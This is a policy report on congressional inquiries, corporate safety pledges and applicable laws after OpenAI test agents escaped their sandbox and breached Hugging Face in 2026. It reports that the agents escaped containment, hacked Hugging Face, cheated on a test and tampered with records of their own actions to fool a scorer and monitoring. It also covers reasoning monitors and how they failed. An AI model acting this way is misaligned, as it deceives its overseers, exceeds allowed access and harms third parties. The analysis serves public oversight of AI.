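In the letter to Johnson, they wrote that Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI development. They wanted public hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath, alongside independent experts. The hearings would cover what caused the recent incidents, whether the companies had been negligent, and what regulation could prevent a repeat.

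Johnson seemed an unlikely ally. Altman had visited Washington in June to urge Congress to fund AI testing rather than require government approval of models. Stanciuc reports that Johnson praised their meeting and described a "light touch" framework. As of August 10, she had found no sign that he had changed his mind. The eventual hearing was in the Senate, where Johnson has no authority.

The letter to OpenAI had 29 signers, all Democrats, according to *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Casar led it with Doris Matsui of California. Ramirez signed it ten days after asking for a briefing.

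Besides the logs, Casar and the other signers wanted to know whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned it that such a breach could happen. They asked whether the company ran its tests on a separate system that it did not monitor by default, as press reports had suggested. They also asked what OpenAI still did not know, and whether the pause in training that Altman had mentioned on a podcast covered every model or only the deactivated prototype.

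OpenAI replied on August 31. It referred the members to its August 6 talk at the Black Hat security conference, its August 26 post, the METR and Redwood investigation, and technical reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. These sources answered many of the questions about the timeline and the models. But readers had to check all five sources against the 23 questions to find out what OpenAI had left out.

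In the September 2 follow-up, Casar (2026) found nine matters unresolved. One was a footnote in OpenAI's reply that acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them. Casar conceded that the reply had some substance because it showed "significant security errors", including improper sandboxing.

In his own summary, Casar said that OpenAI had let its tests continue after both the June 27 alert and the July 5 warning. This was slightly unfair to the company, which did so in June but in July paused some tests for repairs first.

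Casar was also dissatisfied with Anthropic's reply. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) quotes him telling the company that it had not fully answered most of the questions. In particular, Anthropic had not said how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its permitted environment. Two rival companies had given a group of minority members partial answers and no logs, which suggests that the members' lack of power mattered at least as much as anything specific to OpenAI.

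### The senators' inquiries

Pressure in the Senate grew in the second week of September. By then OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigation were public, and AI researchers had begun to express alarm about their own employers. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on September 8 that he was resigning from Anthropic because he thought neither company was acting responsibly.

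Senator Blumenthal wrote to Altman on September 9, asking him to describe every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorization. He cited a Time article in which an OpenAI employee said that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". Blumenthal also asked when the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations, a subject that Casar's 23 questions had not covered.

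He complained that OpenAI had given METR and Redwood data from only one week. The agreed period was longer, but nearly all the transcripts came from its last week, so his complaint is essentially fair.

#### Hawley's investigation

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management. He opened an investigation in a letter dated September 9, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. Axios was the first to report it, on September 10. His investigation came closest to what Public Citizen and its allies had requested, because he belonged to the majority and could call a hearing.

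Hawley wanted internal communications, technical information and the reasoning behind OpenAI leaders' decisions (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He accused the company of cutting important details from its technical report and of giving the outside investigators too little access. He also asked Altman who is liable "when AI goes rogue".

His main charge was that OpenAI had been "reckless" to keep testing after it had detected the agents' misbehavior. Stanciuc thinks OpenAI's own timeline supports the charge. The timeline does show that testing resumed after clear warnings. But whether resuming was reckless depends on what the people who decided to do it knew, and OpenAI says they had not heard about the message board. If that is true, the company failed to pass on a warning, which is a serious fault but different from knowingly ignoring one. The internal messages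 that Hawley asked for could show which happened.

The investigation was to cover "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products" as well as the hack. Hawley cited Coxon's resignation and a warning by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, that AI has a greater than 10 percent chance of killing all humans within the next decade. The broader scope could bring the investigation more attention, but it could easily distract investigators from details of the hack, such as who read which alert on June 27.

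The same day, Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess the safety of OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press report. The agencies have technical staff that most congressional offices lack. His request was more about assessing future risks than finding out what happened in July.

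OpenAI responded to both senators with the same statement to the press. Its spokesperson Nate Evans called the breach "an important moment for AI safety" and pointed to the company's "extensive investigation" and detailed report. Hawley had opened his inquiry because he found that report inadequate, so the statement did not address his complaint.

The letter's supporters gave a guarded reaction. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026) adds "But 'Only a Start'" in its headline. That assessment probably came from Public Citizen, which the site lists among the story's subjects.

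Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, planned a closed-door briefing for members of both parties in mid-September. The speakers were to include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the breach, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

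### The hearing on September 30

Hawley's subcommittee met on September 30, the day before OpenAI's answers were due. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes testimony from five witnesses, none of whom worked at OpenAI.

Chris Painter, METR's president, presented the August findings to the senators and called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of the agents' more ambitious effort to cheat on the test and hide it. According to Liu, Painter said that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the test, but the August report gave a total of tens of thousands or more.

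The other witnesses focused more on what the breach might lead to. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said that AI systems were advancing faster than researchers were learning to monitor them. He recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development and stronger monitoring during training and testing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, warned that companies could soon put AI systems in charge of designing their successors. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, and Hawley discussed who should pay for the damage that agents cause.

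Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, described a case of deliberate misuse in which an AI system directed an attacker toward the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He said that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks well.

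Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He said researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in a way they could not fully understand, and that they have no reliable solution yet. This would be a problem for future investigators, who could subpoena a model's reasoning but could not determine a motive from it if nobody could read it.

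#### The split over China

The senators disagreed, but not along party lines, about whether stricter rules would help China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, worried that slowing development would put the United States at a disadvantage if China imposed no similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, agreed that the country needed better safeguards but said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its economy.

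Gallego's point about China's incentives does not establish what China would do. A government could keep agents under strict control at home and still develop them quickly. Ernst's argument is strongest against a pause, which the open letter did not request. The safeguards its signatories wanted need not stop a company from building better models, but even modest rules would slow it somewhat, because tests take longer when staff must investigate each alert before continuing. The senators would have to weigh that delay against the danger of another breach.

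Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's ranking member, raised the possibility that many incidents never become public. That is a reason not to rely on what companies choose to report, but the subcommittee could do little about it at the hearing because no one from OpenAI was there to question.

By early December, news outlets had mentioned no answer from OpenAI to Hawley's 16 questions, and no subpoena or report from the subcommittee. OpenAI may have answered privately.

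### The fired researchers

On October 29 Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about three safety researchers it had fired: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the breach.

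OpenAI said it had fired the researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers said they had never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. The House members called them "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what they had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to fire them. The disagreement could be over what counts as sensitive or confidential, and the members' questions were well suited to finding out.

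The dismissals mattered to any investigation of the breach because Congress depends on people inside a company to know what to ask for. In their October letter, for example, the members cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

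On August 10, Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI whether anyone had warned it. According to the October letter, OpenAI's August 31 reply did not mention these warnings. If the New York Times account is accurate, this was the reply's most serious omission, because the question was direct and concerned executives' decisions. The warnings would also bear on Hawley's charge of recklessness, since executives who had been warned would find it harder to say they did not know about the danger.

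The members wanted OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked it to maintain a pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

That same day OpenAI announced that in a replay of the Hugging Face breach, its new monitoring systems had flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers have an advantage in a replay because they know what to look for, so the result does not prove that the systems would catch an unfamiliar attack. But it suggests that better monitoring, which employees had reportedly asked for, could have helped.

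### What the election changed

Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate on November 3 (Miller, 2026, *Balance of power latest*). They take over on January 3, 2027, and gain the power to issue subpoenas (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Hawley will lose his chair, because the majority party leads the committees. Kim and Ramirez are the senior Democrats on the two subcommittees that have dealt with the breach, which makes them plausible successors to Hawley and Ogles, though parties reassign these posts in each new Congress.

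The election changes Casar's position most, because from January the chairs whose support he needs to obtain the logs will be fellow Democrats. He sits on the House Oversight Committee, whose top Democrat responded to the result with the words "Lawyer up", according to ABC News' *Democrats take the House* (2026).

Before the election, House Democrats had begun preparing for a new select committee on AI with subpoena power. LaCasse reports that Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California were leading the effort and that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, was open to it. Foster had signed the August 10 letter to OpenAI. The obstacle was that Democrats on committees that already oversee AI might not want to give up some of their jurisdiction. Without a select committee, several existing committees could question OpenAI about the same events, or each could leave the work to the others.

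The breach will also have to compete with newer controversies for lawmakers' attention. Hendrix and Jackson keep a list of technology investigations that lawmakers say they will pursue, with categories including AI companies, data centers, surveillance and Elon Musk's businesses. On November 24, the newest entry was Jeffries's promise to investigate the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Casar was among the lawmakers who had reacted to the Nvidia affair.

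### How far Congress met the request

The signatories had asked Congress to open an investigation "immediately". Ogles and Ramirez wrote to OpenAI the same day, but asked only for a briefing. Hawley's investigation became public 41 days after the letter. It met the literal request, since the letter did not specify what form the investigation should take.

Congress held one hearing after two months, without Altman, well short of the immediate hearings and public answers from him that Public Citizen had demanded in its own statements. The most important facts that members cited came from OpenAI's August report, METR and Redwood, and journalists. OpenAI's reply to Casar may have added some detail on its security errors, but no inquiry had publicly explained the June 27 decision to let the test continue.

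Congress came closer to meeting the request to examine whether frontier model testing needs stronger safeguards and independent oversight. Hobbhahn gave the senators specific recommendations on that subject, and Ohm told them that new laws were necessary. Letters to a company and a hearing could not meet the signatories' other requests, for risk-based guardrails and for preserving the states' authority, because those required legislation.

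### Whether the letter had any influence

No available source shows that the open letter caused any of these steps. Casar, Blumenthal, and Ogles and Ramirez cited news reports, OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and independent researchers in the letters they sent to OpenAI between July 31 and September 9, but they did not cite the open letter.

Some members of Congress had acted before the letter appeared. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, its ranking member, Maria Cantwell, raised the breach at a hearing the week after OpenAI disclosed its role. Within days of that disclosure, a bipartisan group of six House members proposed a bill on security audits, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Hawley and Blumenthal had worked together on AI risk since at least 2025, when they introduced a bill to create a federal program for evaluating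 advanced AI, according to *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office.

The evidence that the open letter had some influence is weak, because it consists mostly of similarities. In their August 10 letter to OpenAI, Casar and his colleagues wrote that Congress must investigate the breach and put federal guardrails in place, which were also two of the open letter's main requests. But lawmakers commonly call for an investigation and new rules after a corporate failure. At the hearing, Hobbhahn said of the recent incidents, "Next time, we may not be so lucky". This is close to the open letter's warning that "we may not be as fortunate next time", but anyone discussing a near miss might say the same.

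Private influence is harder to rule out. Public Citizen put the date July 29 in the letter's file name, so a draft may have existed two days before publication, and advocacy groups often talk to congressional staff without leaving a public record. Tegmark's planned appearance at Sanders' briefing connects one of the signatory organizations to Congress, though he was a prominent critic of AI companies long before the breach. Hawley's investigation was the most consequential of these steps, and he attributed it to the findings OpenAI published on August 26 and the warnings from AI researchers in September. Both came weeks after the letter.

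## The dispute over voluntary commitments and binding rules

The signatories of the open letter concluded from the breach that voluntary commitments are not enough. Their reasoning holds only if such commitments covered OpenAI's test and failed because nobody could enforce them. Later evidence supports much of the conclusion, but the voluntary arrangements the letter criticizes had almost nothing to do with the test.

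### What failed in July

Public Citizen and its allies did not name a commitment that OpenAI had broken. They discussed the Open Secure AI Alliance and linked to President Trump's June order on frontier models, but neither could have failed in July because the Alliance launched after the breach and federal agencies were still writing the testing framework that the order called for.

OpenAI failed to apply its own monitoring practice to this test. It had already built monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and it ran them on many of its large training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents. OpenAI says the monitors it had by August, which it had improved with hindsight, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

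OpenAI also built a test to measure how readily its models attack infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The company found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT.

The missing monitors are better evidence for the signatories' case than anything in their letter. OpenAI had a suitable safeguard but left it off a dangerous test, and no outside authority was in a position to object. Executives had reportedly put speed ahead of two employees' warnings about monitoring. In September, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, made the argument more generally, asking whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history", their first sales of shares to the public, would really regulate themselves at the expense of profit, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs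 feted at White House* (2026).

Other parts of the failure could have happened under binding rules. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, which the agents defeated through unknown flaws. It also says that the leaders who responded to the July 5 warning had not heard about the agents' message board. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether OpenAI lacked information or lacked a strong enough reason to be careful. Better cooperation between companies and government might fix a lack of information, but penalties would be needed to give OpenAI a stronger reason to be careful.

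### The June order and the August framework

On June 2, 2026, five weeks before the agents' July escape, Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under an explicit clause, nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models.

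Some Democrats thought this was too weak even before the breach. At a House hearing on June 4, Rep. Seth Magaziner of Rhode Island asked what would stop a company from selling a model with dangerous hacking skills "to the highest bidder", according to the political news service Legis1. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, spoke for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies. He wanted more information sharing between companies and government, not new mandates.

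The administration went over the finished framework with companies on August 4, four days after the open letter, but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details. According to Fortune (2026), the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

The public knows the framework's contents only from unnamed sources, who told Axios that it covers closed models, which outsiders cannot download, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It defines neither condition clearly. One source said the definition amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

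Even if the order and the framework had been fully in effect, they would probably not have covered the test. The government's 30-day period is counted back from a planned release, and OpenAI never planned to release the internal-only research model. The order lets developers ask whether a model "under development" is covered, so OpenAI could have volunteered the model. But in August officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

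The government's review also has a different purpose, which is to learn how well a model can hack. OpenAI was trying to learn the same thing from ExploitGym when its agents escaped. During the review, the framework limits employees' access to the model and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it. These precautions guard against theft and careless staff but do little to stop the model from hacking other companies.

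In September Axios reported that the framework also has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that a model causes before its release, such as the one in July. A White House official said work with industry on the framework was continuing.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia and its partners formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open security tools. Its members include Hugging Face, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent. The signatories complained that voluntary alliances cannot compel participation, and this one did not include OpenAI, whose agents had caused the breach.

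The Alliance did not set out to regulate tests, though. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues from the breach that defenders need powerful AI that they can inspect, adapt and run themselves, citing the safety filters that obstructed Hugging Face's staff. It warns that blanket restrictions on open frontier models "would weaken defensive capacity".

By joining the Alliance, Hugging Face backed an effort to equip organizations that AI agents might attack, whereas the letter's signatories want to restrict what developers may do. Hugging Face's experience supports the case for open tools but also shows their limits, because the agents gained administrator-level access before the company shut them out. Organizations with fewer security specialists would probably fare worse.

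The two remedies are compatible unless lawmakers write safety rules that open models cannot meet. NVIDIA itself calls for strong safeguards and "rigorous evaluation", and the signatories did not ask Congress to restrict open models.

### The case for a light touch

The Trump administration argues that detailed rules would hold back American companies and quickly go out of date. At a security conference in August, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross warned that an overly prescriptive system could be obsolete within 48 hours. CIO Dive (2026) reports that he wanted a flexible structure for sharing information instead.

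This is a good objection to a law that specifies technical defenses, since OpenAI's agents got around its repairs within days. It is weaker against a general duty to monitor dangerous tests or report break-ins, because companies could change their methods and still comply.

House Speaker Mike Johnson has consistently resisted AI regulation. In March, his office published his promise to "regulate only where we must". After researchers issued warnings in September, he said Congress should not impose "some sort of emergency moratorium", Phifer (2026) reports in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. He also argued that China would overtake the United States if the government began to regulate AI development, according to Murphy (2026) in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*.

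Later that month Johnson said of safety guardrails, "I hope it's voluntary". *'I hope it's voluntary'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johnson also expected product liability law to keep companies in check. That law mainly concerns companies that sell or distribute defective products, so it is not well suited to a research model that OpenAI never sold.

Competition with China is a more serious consideration, but weak safeguards can also slow a company down. After the breach, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company described "significant cost and delays to frontier research", and running its existing monitors on one more test would almost certainly have cost less.

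#### Altman's position

In June 2026 Sam Altman argued for a middle course, asking Congress to increase funding for AI testing at the Commerce Department but not to make companies get approval before releasing a model. The department already tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Altman wanted it to hire more specialists in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* describes the proposal as giving the government the capacity to evaluate models but not the authority to block them.

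OpenAI has a financial interest in this dispute. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reports that federal requirements could reduce the industry's profits if they delayed new models, and that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman's argument could still be right. Testers can find dangers without the power to block a release, and a slow approval office could keep useful security tools from defenders.

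Altman's views have also changed. He endorsed licensing for some models in 2023 but told senators in 2025 that prior approval would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). On July 29, 2026, two days before the open letter, he said he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). By mid-September OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on AI oversight, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026).

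So OpenAI does not now oppose every binding rule, and it may never have. It has mostly objected to requiring approval before release, a requirement that would not have applied to the research model.

#### OpenAI's conduct after the breach

OpenAI's defenders can point out that it behaved fairly well without a federal law requiring it to. It disclosed its role within about a day of discovering it. Its board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review, and the company brought in outside investigators and published a technical report of more than 30 pages. A company expecting penalties might have had its lawyers write a much shorter report.

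But Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and found traces of OpenAI's package service, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret. Companies were slower to disclose the Medicare breach and the break-ins by Google's models, which fewer outsiders knew about. Voluntary disclosure seems to work best when someone else is likely to reveal the problem.

### The promises that followed

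From August on, AI companies made commitments that went much further than the Alliance.

| Step | What it adds | What companies still control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring rules, August | Monitors on tests and reward-based training in which its stronger models use tools | Which alerts count as severe, and whether the rules stay |
| Joint Commitment, September | Internal controls and outside auditors at six companies | Whom they hire |
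| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, October | Employee-like access for six METR staff | Narrow redactions |
| Paris Call, November | Outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents | When outside testing is appropriate |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, November | Access for four outside groups | Redactions, and agreement on what the groups examine |

#### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI's new rules deal most directly with the causes of the breach. They apply to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, including ones OpenAI doesn't plan to release. Severe alerts now go straight to researchers and security engineers, who have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the test. Under this rule, the staff who answered the June 27 alert would probably have had to pause the test if the system had classed the alert as severe. OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely when a task is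 impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents.

Constantin reports that when OpenAI replayed the breach, its new monitors raised an alert 30 hours early. If OpenAI counted back from the first theft of Hugging Face's confidential data, early on July 11, the alert would have come late on July 9. The agents had been on the internet since July 8 and might already have taken over the Modal customer's application. The alert could have protected Hugging Face, but it would not necessarily have kept the agents inside the sandbox.

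#### The White House agreement

On September 29 Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centered on independent audits and internal controls. The plan comes closer than the August framework to covering internal tests, because internal controls can apply long before a release.

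When asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people." The document shows less confidence in self-regulation, saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomes the plan as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. In December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

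#### Outsiders inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the METR staff working at the company to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports. This is an improvement on METR's six days at OpenAI in the summer, but the comparison overstates METR's power. METR can only publish what it finds, while bank examiners work for regulators that can demand records and order a bank to change its behavior.

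OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. The announcement came weeks after the company fired the three researchers who had exchanged messages with Greenblatt, and embedded assessors will learn less if employees are afraid to speak to them.

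#### International pledges and pauses

Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that several developers also agreed in early December to ten principles for responsible AI, drafted after a meeting with King Charles III.

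Companies have sometimes canceled or delayed models voluntarily. In September OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project then estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A company that slows down alone also risks losing ground to rivals, which gives it a reason to keep any pause short.

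#### Whether the promises answer the letter

These steps address part of the signatories' complaint. Outsiders have more access than they did in July, and OpenAI now monitors tests that it did not monitor before. But a company can still refuse to join an agreement, as Google and Meta did with the Paris Call, and nobody can fine a company for breaking one of these promises.

Companies also have reasons besides goodwill to make these promises. Johnson said that AI executives "see the handwriting on the wall" and want to reassure investors and the public. Companies made many of these commitments while Congress was considering binding rules, so they might weaken some of them if that threat disappeared.

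Some industry leaders want a more permanent system. Rubio-Licht reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed a standards body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. That organization has power largely because federal law requires most brokerage firms to join such a body, so an AI version without a similar law would be another voluntary alliance.

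### What a law would have had to require

The evidence that voluntary measures failed in July is strong. Whether a statute would have prevented the breach depends on what the statute required.

A requirement for government approval before release would not have covered the research model. Some newer proposals have the same weakness. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) cites recent loss-of-control incidents and calls for government testing of the most advanced models before release to be "mandatory under the rule of law". Microsoft's position matters because it builds AI and belongs to the Alliance. Microsoft's separate proposal for legal limits on developing the most dangerous capabilities might have covered the experiment that went wrong.

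A duty to isolate dangerous tests would have applied to the experiment but might not have stopped the escape. OpenAI didn't know about the remaining flaws in its rebuilt package service, so an inspector in early July might have approved it. The duty would have helped more if it had also required OpenAI to investigate earlier escapes before continuing, because one team had noticed agents on the internet in May.

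The evidence is strongest for mandatory monitoring, and much of it comes from OpenAI. The company already had the technology and extended it to such tests within weeks of the breach. A legal duty to monitor would also have let the employees who reportedly warned executives cite the law as well as their own judgment. Monitoring would have worked only if OpenAI had acted on the alerts, which it failed to do on June 27.

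A duty to report serious warnings could have brought in outsiders after the June 27 alert, eleven days before the agents returned to the internet on July 8. A regulator with enough expertise might have recognized the danger in that time and ordered OpenAI to stop, but one without it might have filed the report and done nothing. The expertise that Altman asked Congress to fund would therefore be useful under binding rules too. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said at a July hearing that the breach showed the urgency of CAISI's work, and he wanted to give CAISI more resources, according to FedScoop.

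Lawmakers would also have had to foresee the problem. A law passed in early 2026 might well have regulated only released models, since the June order and Altman's campaign against approvals both focused on release.

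## Which laws and bills would have applied to the breach

California's law on frontier models was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The European Union also had such a law in force, though lawyers disagree about whether it covers tests of unreleased models. Hacking laws also applied, though legislators wrote them with human intruders in mind. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027, and members of Congress proposed several more between July and October 2026.

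| Law or bill | Covers internal tests? | Safeguards required beforehand | Duty to report | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | The company's own published plan | Within 15 days, to the state, but probably not for this breach | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Probably | A published plan | Within 72 hours, to the state | No annual audit | $1 million for a first violation |
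| EU AI Act | Disputed | Assessment and reduction of risks | Serious incidents, without undue delay, to the European Commission | The Commission can evaluate models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US and California hacking laws | Once agents enter someone else's computer | None | None | None before a court case | Prison, fines, damages or court orders |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | A plan that meets federal minimum standards | Within 72 hours, to the Commerce Department | Annual audits and licensed verifiers | $1 million per violation per day; more for defying an emergency order |

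### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a type listed in the law, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model's escape from its developer's control.

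The law covers a company's internal use of its own models. The plan must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of those risks. But companies choose their own safeguards, and the law doesn't require a secure sandbox, monitoring of tests, or an outside audit.

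Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own published plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which may be OpenAI's greatest exposure under the law. If the test lacked protections that OpenAI's plan called for, the company could have violated the law even though nobody was hurt. In September, Rep. Casar considered it unresolved whether the test had those protections. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case over such a violation.

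The duty to report is narrower. A company has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, and the law recognizes four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

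The breach caused no known injuries, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the rule on deception could apply. OpenAI's agents tampered with some records of their own actions, and California's attorney general could argue that this was deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI could answer that the tampering was meant to fool an automated scorer, and that cheating on a test doesn't show a higher risk of mass casualties.

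KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that OpenAI did not have to report the breach, partly because the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation the company was running. But the exclusion covers only deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking rather than deception. KQED's conclusion is still probably right, because it would be hard to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

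The public might have learned very little even from a mandatory report. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work isn't finished. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill on frontier models and signed SB 53 after Wiener softened it to overcome industry opposition.

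SB 53 also bars developers from punishing some whistleblowers. It protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring might qualify. The protection does not cover messages to outside researchers, such as those the three fired researchers exchanged with Greenblatt.

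### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has opened registration for developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Had the law been in force in July, the shorter deadline would have applied to the breach only if New York's definition of an incident includes a loss of control that injures nobody.

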